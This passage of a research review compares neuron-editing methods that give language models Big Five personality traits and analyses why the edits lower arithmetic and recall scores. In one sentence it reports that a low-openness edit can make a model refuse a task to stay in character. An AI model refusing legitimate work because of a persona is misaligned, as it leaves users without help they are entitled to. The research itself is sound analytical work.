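| HotpotQA, F1 | 25.2 | −1.0 / −2.8 | −3.0 / −2.7 | −2.1 / −2.3 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 66.4 | −5.1 / −6.5 | −6.2 / −8.2 | −4.0 / −5.9 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 60.6 | −3.6 / −4.3 | −4.4 / −5.3 | −2.9 / −3.8 |

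The large difference between NPTI and DPN-LE is on GSM8K, and most of it comes from the low-trait edits, where NPTI loses 40.8 points and DPN-LE loses 5.1. The gap is much smaller for the high-trait edits, and for high conscientiousness the losses are nearly the same (5.2 points with NPTI and 5.4 with DPN-LE).

The methods perform similarly on HotpotQA. Averaged over both directions, NPTI's exact-match score falls least, by 0.5 points, compared with 1.0 for DPN-LE_w and 1.5 for DPN-LE. Zheng and colleagues compare each method's worse direction, which puts DPN-LE_w slightly ahead. Neither ranking is reliable, because a score of 13% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A model that starts at 13% also can't fall far, so exact match on this benchmark would show little even if an edit did serious harm.

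On TriviaQA, plain DPN-LE loses slightly more than NPTI in both directions, and the weighted version loses slightly less. Editing about 97% fewer neurons therefore did not clearly reduce the damage to factual recall.

On TriviaQA, the unedited model scores 66.4 for exact match but 60.6 for F1. An exact match earns full F1 credit, so F1 can't be lower than exact match if both use the same reference answers. The exact-match script must accept some replies that aren't exact matches, perhaps any reply that contains the answer.

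Some individual edits did far more harm than average. With NPTI set to low openness, the model solved only 9% of the GSM8K problems, and with low extraversion it solved 15%. DPN-LE's largest loss on GSM8K was 18.8 points, for high neuroticism. On TriviaQA exact match, DPN-LE had the largest loss of any method, 13.5 points, again for high neuroticism. NPTI's largest loss there was 11.5 points, for low openness.

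DPN-LE_w did worst on GSM8K for low extraversion, with a loss of 17.9 points. Plain DPN-LE edits the same neurons at the same strength and moves each of them at least as far, but it lost only 13.2 points there, so a smaller edit can do more damage.

### Why the two NPTI results disagree

Deng and colleagues give the same strength, 1.4, for the same model. Wei and colleagues report a third set of GSM8K results, using IRIS, a variant of NPTI that searches for neurons topic by topic and gives more weight to the topics closest to the question. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy for each edit.

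| Edit | NPTI, in the DPN-LE paper | NPTI, in its own paper | IRIS | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | −66.0 | −4.1 | −9.5 | −5.0 |
| Low extraversion | −60.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 | −13.2 |
| Low agreeableness | −33.2 | −3.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Low conscientiousness | −29.3 | −1.9 | −8.4 | −1.7 |
| High neuroticism | −27.6 | −2.4 | −2.1 | −18.8 |
| High openness | −17.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −15.6 |
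| High agreeableness | −15.1 | −1.1 | −6.4 | −5.8 |
| Low neuroticism | −15.1 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −7.0 |
| High extraversion | −14.6 | −1.2 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| High conscientiousness | −5.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| Average | −28.4 | −1.8 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| Unedited score | 75.4 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 75.4 |

The two NPTI columns differ by a factor of about 15, but the ten edits fall in nearly the same order in both, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Low openness, low extraversion and low agreeableness do the most damage in both columns, and high conscientiousness does the least. Some of this agreement may be luck, since a GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.2 points and most of the changes in the second column are small. But if Zheng and colleagues had edited the wrong neurons, the two orders would be unlikely to match so well. More likely, both experiments produced the same kind of harm, and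 one of them used either a larger edit or a more sensitive test.

IRIS does not replicate NPTI exactly, because it caps low-trait neurons only for topics whose weight exceeds 0.10. The weights of its 30 topics add up to 1, so it probably caps fewer neurons than NPTI. Still, its average loss is much closer to the one Deng and colleagues found. Both groups tested GSM8K with the settings in Meta's Llama 3 documentation, so the test setup may well explain the discrepancy.

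Several differences could account for the gap:

- Meta's settings for GSM8K put eight solved problems before the question. Zheng and colleagues don't say how many they used, if any. Solved examples might keep an edited model working step by step when it would otherwise just chat.
- NPTI's template for personality questions tells the model to imagine it is a real person and not to "overthink" its answer. Running GSM8K through that template could turn a calculation into a casual reply.
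- A script has to find the final number in each response. An edited model might reach the right answer and then keep talking, or leave out the phrase that the script looks for.
- Deng and colleagues penalised repeated tokens when they generated text for the neuron search. The same penalty would be awkward in arithmetic, where a solution has to repeat numbers. A tight limit on response length could also cut off a talkative model before it reached the answer.
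- NPTI edits gate values and DPN-LE edits activations. If Zheng and colleagues ran both methods through the same code and added NPTI's amounts to the activation, they tested a different edit.

Readers can check the edit rule in RUCAIBox's *NPTI*, the code repository for Deng and colleagues' paper, which has scripts for finding the neurons, editing them and scoring the answers. The repository also lists each selected neuron with its layer, its difference in activation frequency and its 95th-percentile value. The neuron counts in the two papers roughly agree. However, the repository's README describes no script for GSM8K, and the DPN-LE paper doesn't give the GSM8K prompt or the rule for extracting answers. Zheng and colleagues link to their own code, which may contain both. If it doesn't, running the low-openness edit with and without the eight examples would test the first explanation directly.

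Another check, which doesn't require GSM8K, is to measure the fluency of the NPTI version that Zheng and colleagues ran. They took NPTI's trait and fluency scores (9.43 and 9.86) from the original paper and give no such scores for their own runs, so it is unclear whether the version that solved 9% of the GSM8K problems still wrote fluently. A fluency score well below 9.86 would suggest that their edit was stronger than the original.

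Deng and colleagues, who developed NPTI, also tested it on IFEval and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Under IFEval's strict scoring, NPTI lost 2.5 points on average and 5.2 at worst, for high extraversion. Its largest loss in any of their tests, including arithmetic, was 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA for high neuroticism. IRIS gained a point on CommonsenseQA for the same trait and direction.

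The larger GSM8K losses have not been reproduced, so they are weak evidence about the effects of editing many neurons. All three groups measured these losses only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is also unknown whether editing would affect other models the same way.

### Comparing edits at equal trait strength

Even if their GSM8K figures are right, Zheng and colleagues compare a strong personality change from NPTI with a weaker one from DPN-LE. At the strength of 0.8 used for the benchmarks, DPN-LE averages 8.02, about 2 points above the neutral score of 6 (an unedited Qwen model averaged 5.99 in their tests). NPTI averages 9.43, which is 3.4 points above neutral.

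DPN-LE's higher score of 9.11 probably reflects choosing the best strength separately for each edit. The best strength for low agreeableness is 1.5, almost twice the benchmark setting. The GSM8K gain of 1.1 points for that edit is therefore weak evidence of how the version with the strongest personality would score.

For three of the ten edits (high extraversion, high neuroticism and high openness), DPN-LE's best strength is 0.8, the same strength used in the benchmarks. On these edits, DPN-LE lost an average of 13.5 points on GSM8K and NPTI lost 19.9, but DPN-LE lost more on TriviaQA exact match, 9.4 points against 6.1. On the other seven edits, DPN-LE lost 5.3 points on GSM8K and NPTI lost 32.0, but DPN-LE was running below its best strength.

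A fair comparison would run each method at several strengths and measure the trait score and benchmark scores each time. Plotting the drop in benchmark score against the trait score gives a curve for each method, so the drops can be compared at the same trait score. Suppose method A loses 5 benchmark points at a trait score of 8.0 and 14 at 9.4, while method B loses 3 and 12. Testing A at 8.0 and B at 9.4 would make A look better by 7 points, although B does less damage at both trait scores.

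The published GSM8K results give only one point on each curve:

| Method | Trait score | Average GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPN-LE | 8.02 | 7.7 |
| DPN-LE_w | 7.84 | 6.5 |
| NPTI, in the DPN-LE paper | 9.43 | 28.4 |
| NPTI, in its own paper | 9.43 | 1.8 |

If the last row is right, NPTI produces a stronger personality with less damage, which would reverse Zheng and colleagues' conclusion. But DPN-LE's losses might shrink under the same test setup, so we can't tell from these rows which method is better.

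Completing the curves would mostly require testing NPTI at lower strengths, because no published DPN-LE setting reaches a trait score of 9.43. Wei and colleagues ran NPTI and IRIS at strengths from 0.9 to 1.5 and found that the trait score generally rose with strength. IRIS at 1.3 scored higher than NPTI at 1.4. They did not repeat GSM8K at each strength, so their curves show how the trait score changes but not how GSM8K performance does.

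γ doesn't affect NPTI's capping rule, so weakening the whole edit also requires a second control that moves positive gate values only part of the way to zero. Researchers should plot each trait and direction separately, because the published trait scores combine both poles and the damage can differ greatly between them.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

The simplest alternative to editing neurons is to tell the model what personality to adopt. Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One uses a single adjective, as in "you are an extraverted person", and the other, called P², uses a full description written by ChatGPT.

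| Method | Trait score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| One adjective | 8.69 | 9.83 |
| Full description | 9.35 | 9.90 |
| DPN-LE | 9.11 | 9.08 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |

The full description beats DPN-LE on both scores and comes close to NPTI. Prompting did less well in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the description scored 8.19 and the adjective 8.44, compared with 8.89 for DPN-LE. Editing may therefore be more useful in models that don't follow personality prompts well.

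Small differences between these scores may not be real. With the same model and test set, the adjective prompt scored 8.69 on average in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 8.39 in Deng and colleagues'. For openness alone, the scores were 7.42 and 6.31. The gap between DPN-LE and NPTI is 0.32, about as large as the 0.30 difference between the two average scores for the adjective prompt.

Neither group tested the prompted models on GSM8K or the other benchmarks, so their papers don't show whether prompting does less damage than editing. Prompting can also lower accuracy. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to favour either logic or empathy. In Llama 3.2 3B, these prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 3.7 and 5.7 points. In Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K accuracy fell by only 0.3 and 0.2 points.

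The same study included models trained to have these preferences by rewarding one response over another. Of 24 changes in benchmark accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points, and the largest was a loss of 2.25 points. Training a preference can therefore leave measured abilities almost intact, although this comparison covered thinking and feeling preferences, not the Big Five.

The personality can matter more than these averages suggest. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), shaping a model towards low conscientiousness lowered its MMLU score from 77.8 to 69.8, while high conscientiousness left it at 76.5. A model playing a careless person may answer carelessly. Similarly, Wei and colleagues note that low openness can make a model refuse a task to stay in character. IRIS's largest loss on GSM8K also came from the low-openness edit.

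A prompt baseline would help separate the damage caused by playing a character from the damage caused by editing neurons. For example, prompting the model with a description of a careless person might lower its score on an unrelated test by 8 points. If a neuron edit that produces the same trait score also lowers the test score by 8 points, the edit has done no measurable extra damage.

### Matching real people's questionnaire answers

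DPN-LE does much worse than NPTI on a test that requires finer control. The test uses the answers of 300 real people to the IPIP-NEO-300 personality questionnaire, in which each person rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5. An edited model has to reproduce one person's ratings. Its score for each trait is the average absolute difference between its ratings and the person's, and the total is the sum over the five traits. Lower scores are better.

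NPTI's total error is 3.50, an average of 0.70 points per rating. DPN-LE's is 6.75, an average of 1.35 points, and DPN-LE_w's is 6.64. DPN-LE does slightly better than the P² description prompt (7.03) but worse than giving the unedited model a few examples (5.96).

NPTI, however, uses the person's scores on a shorter, 120-item questionnaire to guide its edit, and DPN-LE doesn't. Zheng and colleagues searched extensively for good settings, and they attribute the weaker result to a trade-off between editing few neurons and matching a person closely. They may be right, but the test can't show this when only NPTI uses those scores.

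### What fluency scores miss

Fluency scores are a poor substitute for tests of reasoning. At a strength of 0.8, DPN-LE's fluency for neuroticism was 9.94 out of 10, but the high-neuroticism edit lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points and the TriviaQA score by 13.5.

The judge's instructions explain much of this. Deng and colleagues show the judge the answer without the question and ask how smoothly and naturally it conveys thoughts and emotions. A well-written answer with a wrong fact or sum can get full marks. The answers also concern everyday dilemmas, which rarely require the model to calculate anything or recall an obscure fact.

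Reasoning tasks also magnify small errors. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 95% of the time, it solves about 77% of such problems. If an edit lowers per-step accuracy to 90%, the model solves about 59%. The text would read just as smoothly, because most steps would still be right and the wrong ones would look like ordinary arithmetic.

### A protocol for measuring damage

1. Run all methods with the same code, prompts and judge, and publish the settings: the number of solved examples, the length limit, the decoding rule and the way the script extracts answers.
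2. Measure the trait, fluency and unrelated abilities at the same strength. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did this, testing steered models on 11 MMLU topics and 500 questions from ARC-Challenge with the settings used to generate its personality responses.
3. Test several strengths for each trait and direction, and compare losses at equal trait scores. Choose the strengths on one set of questions and report the results on another.
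4. Include the unedited model, a prompt that describes the personality, and a random-neuron control, which applies the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Match the overall size of the random edit too, since random neurons may have smaller activations.
5. Cover several abilities, including arithmetic, factual recall and instruction following. Add output drift, which is the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, to catch changes that the benchmarks don't cover.
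6. Compare the edited and unedited models question by question. If an edit breaks 150 of GSM8K's 1,319 answers and fixes 100 others, accuracy falls by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The net loss alone would hide how many answers changed.
7. Read a sample of the failures and count wrong calculations, refusals, cut-off responses and correct answers that the script missed. A refusal calls for a different remedy from a calculation error, and an answer that the script missed is not damage at all.

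## Why edits damage unrelated abilities

Researchers pick trait neurons using text about personality, but editing those neurons can also make a model worse at arithmetic or factual recall. There are four plausible explanations: the edited neurons may also serve other tasks, the combined change to the residual stream may be too large, the edit may hold neurons at values they rarely take, or the trait itself may lead to worse answers. More than one can apply to the same edit, but the remedies differ. For example, choosing other neurons won't help if the model answers badly because it is acting nervous.

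### Neurons that serve other tasks

Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage to multifunctional neurons, which serve both personality and general knowledge. In their plots of MLP activations, high-trait and low-trait samples form separate clusters, and they say these neurons lie where the clusters meet. But each point in the plots is a sample, not a neuron, and every sample is a personality prompt, so the plots can't show which neurons also matter for arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that extraversion and neuroticism overlap with reasoning, because GSM8K scores fell most when DPN-LE_w, the weighted version of their method, lowered extraversion or raised neuroticism. But that drop is the damage the overlap is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence of the overlap.

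Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested sharing more directly. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state at a model's penultimate layer, so the results may not apply exactly to MLP neurons. In GPT-2, they listed the 30% of coordinates most active on positive film reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for random lists. The overlap probably overstates the sharing, because a coordinate that is large on all text will appear in both lists.

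Their editing experiment is more informative. They set the selected coordinates to zero to make a model unable to recognise one class of text, such as sports news. One edit zeroed the coordinates on every input, and the other zeroed a coordinate only when its value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target class. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target class and on the other classes in the same dataset.

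| Model and dataset | Target class, always zero | Target class, zero in range | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
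| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Both edits removed the target class about equally well, but the restricted edit harmed the other classes less, as one would expect if a single coordinate carried several concepts at different values. The restricted edit still did great harm in Llama, perhaps because the ranges are wide. A band of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers almost 99% of a normal distribution, so many values for other classes also fall inside it.

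Setting 30% of Llama's coordinates to zero to remove a news topic lowered accuracy on the other news topics by 66 points, while MMLU accuracy, which measures general knowledge, fell only from 53% to 51%. Edits may do the most damage to concepts that resemble the target, although this edit was so close to the end of the model that it could disturb little later computation.

Damage can also spread when the trait and the damaged ability share no neurons. Under superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain, reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose a later layer reads a feature needed for arithmetic along a direction whose cosine with the trait's direction is 0.1. A push of 20 units along the trait's direction then changes that reading by 2. A nonlinear readout can filter out small interference, but a strong enough push will produce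 more than it can remove. Damage would then stay low at low strengths and climb quickly at higher ones, much as the loss of fluency does with DPN-LE. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists such entanglement as a hypothesis for why steering vectors alter unrelated features.

### The size of the combined push

An edit that changes each activation by δᵢ adds the sum of the terms δᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. How fast this sum grows with the number of neurons depends on the directions of the output vectors. If n output vectors all have length 1 and each activation changes by δ, the length of the sum is

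δ × √(n + n(n − 1)c)

where c is the average cosine between pairs of the vectors, after flipping any vector whose neuron the edit lowers. If the vectors are orthogonal, c is 0 and the length is δ√n. If they all point the same way, c is 1 and the length is δn.

NPTI edits about 30 times as many neurons as DPN-LE. With the same change per neuron, its combined change would be about 5.5 times as large if the neurons' output vectors were orthogonal, and 30 times as large if they all pointed in the same direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 43,000 vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but unrelated vectors give roughly the same result as orthogonal ones because their overlaps tend to cancel.

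Even slight alignment matters with so many neurons. At an average cosine of 0.01, the push is about 147δ for DPN-LE's 1,424 neurons and 4,341δ for NPTI's 43,363, which is 29.5 times as large. Some alignment is likely, because the methods select neurons whose activations differ between the same two sets of text and then move them all towards one set.

The real ratio could be higher or lower, since NPTI and DPN-LE don't change each neuron by the same amount. Neither paper reports how far its edits move the residual stream, which researchers could measure by comparing the stream with and without the edit. They would also need to consider the direction of the shift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that a measure of shift that weights heavily used directions more correlated strongly with lost accuracy on six benchmarks.

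NPTI's results give some support to the idea that editing more neurons does more damage. Openness has the most neurons (59,983) and the largest GSM8K loss in Zheng and colleagues' tests (41.8 points), both averaged over its high and low edits. Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness follow in that order on both measures, with conscientiousness lowest at 27,275 neurons and a loss of 17.3 points. The order is the same for the much smaller GSM8K losses that Deng and colleagues measured, and for the exact-match losses on TriviaQA.

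However, a trait with more neurons past the cutoff may also have larger differences in activation frequency, and NPTI changes a neuron's activation more when that difference is larger. The number of neurons can't explain why DPN-LE's average GSM8K loss ranges from 2.3 points for agreeableness to 12.9 for neuroticism, because DPN-LE edits almost the same number for every trait.

### Activations outside their normal range

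A constant edit also changes neurons on tokens where the trait has no role. Deng and colleagues scale NPTI's edit by a₉₅, the 95th percentile of the neuron's original values, and add it to whatever value the neuron already has. For a neuron with a 50-point difference in activation frequency, they add 1.36 × a₉₅ to the gate value. A gate value of zero becomes 1.36 × a₉₅, and one already at the 95th percentile becomes 2.36 × a₉₅. Both exceed a₉₅, although Deng and colleagues say the scaling "ensures the modification respects each neuron's upper bounds".

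At the strength of 1.4 that Deng and colleagues use, the amount added to any neuron with a difference above about 24 points exceeds a₉₅. Even on a token where the neuron's gate value was zero, the new value is higher than 95% of the original ones.

Keeping each neuron within its normal range wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the combination can still be unusual. Suppose an edit raises 100 independent neurons by one standard deviation each. Every individual value is unremarkable, but the average of all 100 normally has a standard deviation only a tenth as large as a single neuron's, so the edit moves the average by ten of its own standard deviations. Neurons tied to a trait are not independent, and a persona prompt may raise many of them together, but the same combination could still be very rare when the model is doing long division.

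Later layers learned to work with the activations that occurred during training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that these activations lie near a low-dimensional surface within the space of possible values. In its account, stronger steering moves the activations further from the surface, and the remaining layers decode them less reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers a similar account as a hypothesis. Neither paper makes a specific prediction about MLP neurons.

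Haider and colleagues found that replacing the selected coordinates with a mean value raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7.4 to 8.8. Setting them to zero raised Llama's perplexity by only 4.6 to 5.8, from a starting value of 7.0. Imposing a typical value everywhere can therefore do more harm than imposing zero. When they replaced only the values already within the target concept's range, perplexity rose by less than 0.7. That edit also makes smaller changes on fewer inputs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unusual values from the effect of larger changes.

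### Answering in character

Some of the damage may come from the trait itself, in which case it would occur however the model acquired the trait. When Deng and colleagues used NPTI to raise neuroticism, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 76.5% to 69.5%. They read the responses and found that the model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, which they say led to wrong answers.

With high conscientiousness, the model instead explained its answers in more detail, and its scores rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on IFEval and 0.6 on CommonsenseQA. Each gain is small enough to be noise. Low conscientiousness, which edits the same 27,275 neurons but swaps which are raised and which are capped, lowered all three scores by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

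The effect of editing extraversion also depends on direction. Under IFEval's looser scoring, the high-extraversion edit lowered the score by 5.4 points and the low-extraversion edit by only 0.2, perhaps because a talkative model might ignore a word limit. The two edits in each pair use the same neurons, so the number of neurons can't explain the differences, but NPTI treats raised and capped neurons differently, which might. Testing a prompted persona with the same trait score would avoid this problem because it involves no neuron edits.

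The CommonsenseQA losses also do not rise with the number of neurons. Neuroticism has the second-smallest set of NPTI neurons but by far the largest average loss on this benchmark, 3.9 points, compared with 0.7 for openness. An anxious manner may affect a choice between plausible everyday answers more than it affects a calculation.

### A formula for output drift

The explanations based on neurons can be put into numbers by asking how far an edit moves the model's predictions on ordinary text. *CANS* gives a formula for small edits that multiply activations. Let αⱼ be the multiplier for neuron j, so that αⱼ = 1 leaves it alone, and let Δαⱼ = αⱼ − 1. The output drift is

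K = average of [ln p(y) − ln p_α(y)]

where p(y) is the probability that the unedited model gives to a continuation y, p_α(y) is the probability after the edit, and the average is over continuations written by the unedited model.

The formula follows in four steps:

1. With no edit, the two probabilities are equal and K is zero.
2. KL divergence is never negative, so K has its minimum there and its slope is zero. The first term that matters for a small edit is therefore the quadratic one, K ≈ ½ ΣⱼΣₖ FⱼₖΔαⱼΔαₖ, where Fⱼₖ is the second derivative of K.
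3. Let sⱼ be the rate at which ln p_α(y) changes with αⱼ at the unedited model. The probabilities of all continuations add up to 1 whatever the edit. Differentiating that sum twice shows that Fⱼₖ is the average of sⱼsₖ.
4. Keeping only the terms with j = k gives

K ≈ ½ Σⱼ FⱼΔαⱼ²

Here Fⱼ, the average of sⱼ², measures how sensitive the model's output is to neuron j. It is large if a small change in the neuron's multiplier would noticeably raise or lower the probability of text the model normally writes. The same derivation works for an edit that adds a constant, if Fⱼ instead measures sensitivity to the added amount.

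In a two-token example, the approximation is accurate for a small edit but overestimates the drift from a larger one. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely and a neuron currently contributes 1 to the log-odds of "yes". Its F is 0.25. Doubling the neuron raises the log-odds from 0 to 1, and the formula gives a drift of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. Multiplying the neuron by five raises the log-odds to 4, and the formula gives 2.0, while the exact drift is 1.32.

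### Spreading a change over more neurons

Suppose n neurons are equally sensitive and equally useful for producing a trait, and the trait requires a fixed total change T. Each neuron then needs a change of T/n, and the drift is

½ × n × F × (T/n)² = FT²/(2n)

Spreading the same total change over n neurons instead of one divides the damage by n. For a total change of T = 10, changing ten neurons by 1 each causes damage of 5F, and changing 1,000 neurons by 0.01 each causes damage of 0.05F.

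If each neuron instead changes by a fixed amount c, the drift is ½nFc², so 30 times as many neurons cause 30 times the drift. Zheng and colleagues tested larger sets this way, keeping the strength at 1.0 and adding neurons. The fall in fluency they found therefore shows that editing many neurons is harmful at a fixed strength per neuron, but not that it is harmful in itself.

The benefit of spreading depends heavily on the interactions that the simple formula ignores. If all the neurons affect the output in exactly the same way, changing many of them slightly is no different from changing one of them a lot, and the drift is ½FT² for any n. More generally, if the sⱼ have an average correlation of r, the drift is

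½FT² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

If the correlation between neurons is r = 0.01, spreading a change over 1,000 neurons divides the damage by about 91, not 1,000. Adding more neurons cannot bring the damage below 1% of its original value. Trait neurons probably have some positive correlation, since an edit moves them all towards the same style of writing. Part of that shared shift is the intended change in personality.

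Real neurons also differ in how much they help express the trait. If those further down a ranking contribute less, the total change has to grow as the set grows. Zheng and colleagues' weighted version, DPN-LE_w, allows a rough comparison. With the top 1% of neurons at strength 1.0, it edits twice as many neurons as DPN-LE does with the top 0.5% and moves them by up to a quarter less. It averaged 8.48 for the trait and 9.10 for fluency, slightly below DPN-LE's 8.59 and 9.33. Extraversion accounts for most of the gap, and the other four traits are nearly level. A proper test would halve the strength each time the number of neurons doubled, then adjust it until the trait scores matched.

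Another serious limit is that the changes must be small. *CANS* reports that almost all the formula's predictions were within 20% of the measured drift when the researchers halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. This suggests that interactions between neurons in those sets were modest. The paper also warns that extreme multipliers can make the approximation unreliable.

DPN-LE may already leave that region at its higher strengths. By the formula, raising γ from 1.0 to 1.5 should multiply the drift by 2.25, but the average fluency loss, measured from a perfect 10, grew nearly sevenfold, from 0.67 to 4.58. Although fluency loss need not be proportional to drift, it would be unwise to predict broken text at high strengths from measurements at low ones.

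### Equal numbers of neurons, unequal damage

Another experiment in *CANS* kept the number of neurons and the multiplier fixed. The researchers ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by Fⱼ and took sets of 8,000 (1.7% of the total), each from a different part of the ranking. They doubled the activations of one set at a time, then measured the drift on ordinary text and the model's general capability. Sets from different parts of the ranking produced different amounts of drift, and capability was lower where drift was higher.

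Each set had 4,000 neurons, so the number of neurons can't explain the differences. With every Δαⱼ equal to 1, the predicted drift is 4,000 times the set's average F. Editing insensitive neurons should therefore do little damage, and editing a much smaller set of sensitive ones could do more. In a separate test in the same paper, switching off 68 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selected for hallucination by Gao and colleagues' method, lowered average capability by 17.4 points.

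The 8,000-neuron experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of which neurons an edit changes from the effect of how far it moves them. Doubling moves an activation of 3 by 3 and an activation of 0.1 by 0.1. Fⱼ measures sensitivity to the multiplier, so neurons with large activations tend to rank higher, and the sets with more drift may also have received larger changes. Adding an equal change to every neuron, scaled by the length of its output vector, would test sensitivity on its own. Repeating the experiment with trait neurons would also help, since this ranking doesn't depend on personality.

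### Whether suppressing a trait costs more

Zheng and colleagues noticed that NPTI usually did more damage when lowering a trait than when raising it. They suggest that lowering a trait is harder because the model has to inhibit its existing way of writing, while raising one only amplifies signals that are already there. The table compares the two by showing the loss from the low-trait edit minus the loss from the high-trait edit, in percentage points. A positive number means that lowering the trait caused a larger loss.

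| Trait | NPTI on GSM8K, in the DPN-LE paper | NPTI on GSM8K, in its own paper | DPN-LE on GSM8K | DPN-LE_w on GSM8K | DPN-LE on TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +48.4 | +3.3 | −10.6 | −3.5 | +6.3 |
| Conscientiousness | +24.2 | +2.2 | −3.7 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| Extraversion | +45.7 | +2.2 | +7.2 | +13.7 | −3.1 |
| Agreeableness | +18.1 | +2.1 | −6.9 | −5.6 | +6.8 |
| Neuroticism | −12.5 | −1.9 | −11.8 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
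| Average | +24.8 | +1.6 | −5.2 | −1.2 | +1.9 |

In both NPTI columns, suppressing a trait does more damage than raising it for every trait except neuroticism. With DPN-LE's own edits, raising the trait does more damage on GSM8K for four of the five traits. On TriviaQA, suppression does more damage for three traits and slightly more on average. Since the result changes with the method and the benchmark, suppressing a trait can't be inherently more damaging.

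On a more generous reading, edits may do damage by moving the model away from its usual personality. Zheng and colleagues say that unedited models typically operate in a "positive state". If that state is calm as well as open and agreeable, raising neuroticism should do more damage than lowering it, as it does in every column. This explanation fits all five traits for NPTI and four for DPN-LE on TriviaQA, but only two for DPN-LE on GSM8K.

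DPN-LE is the cleaner test because its two edits are exact opposites. The drift formula gives the same result for both, since squaring removes the sign. Accuracy can still differ between them, because changed predictions may correct wrong answers as well as introduce new errors. For agreeableness, GSM8K accuracy fell by 5.8 points in the high direction and rose by 1.1 in the low direction. The average loss was 2.3 points, with each direction about 3.5 points away from it.

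NPTI raises one set of neurons and caps the other, so its edits for raising and lowering a trait are not opposites. If the unedited model usually writes like someone high in openness, the high-openness neurons will often be active in ordinary text. Lowering openness caps those neurons, while raising it caps neurons that were already mostly inactive. The asymmetry between the two directions could therefore come from the capping rule. Running the capping step alone in both directions would test this.

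Suppression might still do more damage at full strength. Zheng and colleagues ran DPN-LE's benchmarks at a strength of 0.8 in both directions, but for all five traits, the low direction needed a greater strength than the high direction to reach its highest trait score. For neuroticism, the low direction needed 1.3 and the high direction 0.8. By the drift formula, the low-direction settings would cause 1.4 to 2.6 times as much drift as the high-direction ones, depending on the trait. GSM8K scores at the settings with the highest trait scores would show whether the reversal persists.

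## Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

NPTI and DPN-LE score a neuron by how its activity differs between two sets of text. Researchers can instead estimate how much a neuron changes the words the model is likely to write. A similar estimate on ordinary text shows how much harm editing that neuron might do. The CANS method uses both estimates to decide how much to adjust every neuron in the model.

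### Neurons that respond but have little effect

Even a neuron with a high Cohen's d and a large mean difference can be useless for editing, because later layers may barely use its output vector or other neurons may cancel its effect.

*Perturbation Probing* found many neurons in Qwen3-4B that react strongly to a change in the prompt but whose output vectors barely push towards the words that express the behaviour. The paper calls these neurons "responders". The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the digits in a sum or the person a question was about, and picked 50 neurons for each of eight behaviours. Setting a behaviour's 50 neurons to zero had no effect for six of the eight, including factual recall, mathematics and writing code. When the researchers zeroed 200 of the factual-recall neurons, the model lost at most one of 16 answers.

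### Activation times gradient

Let L be the log-probability that the model gives to a chosen word. The gradient ∂L/∂aᵢ is the rate at which L changes as the activation of neuron i changes. The neuron acts only through its output vector vᵢ, so

∂L/∂aᵢ = vᵢ · G

where G is the gradient of L with respect to the MLP block's output. G reflects everything the later layers do with that output. If they ignore the direction of vᵢ, the gradient is zero, however active the neuron is.

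The usual influence score multiplies the two:

aᵢ × ∂L/∂aᵢ

A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of L with respect to that activation. It estimates how much L would rise if the activation doubled, or fall if it dropped to zero. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, doubling the activation raises L by about 0.2, which makes the word about 22% more likely. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 scores only 0.005. One forward pass and one backward pass give every neuron's score.

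The product also avoids the scaling problem of the mean difference. If a neuron's input weights uᵢ are ten times larger and its output vector ten times shorter, the activation grows tenfold but the gradient shrinks tenfold, so the influence score stays the same.

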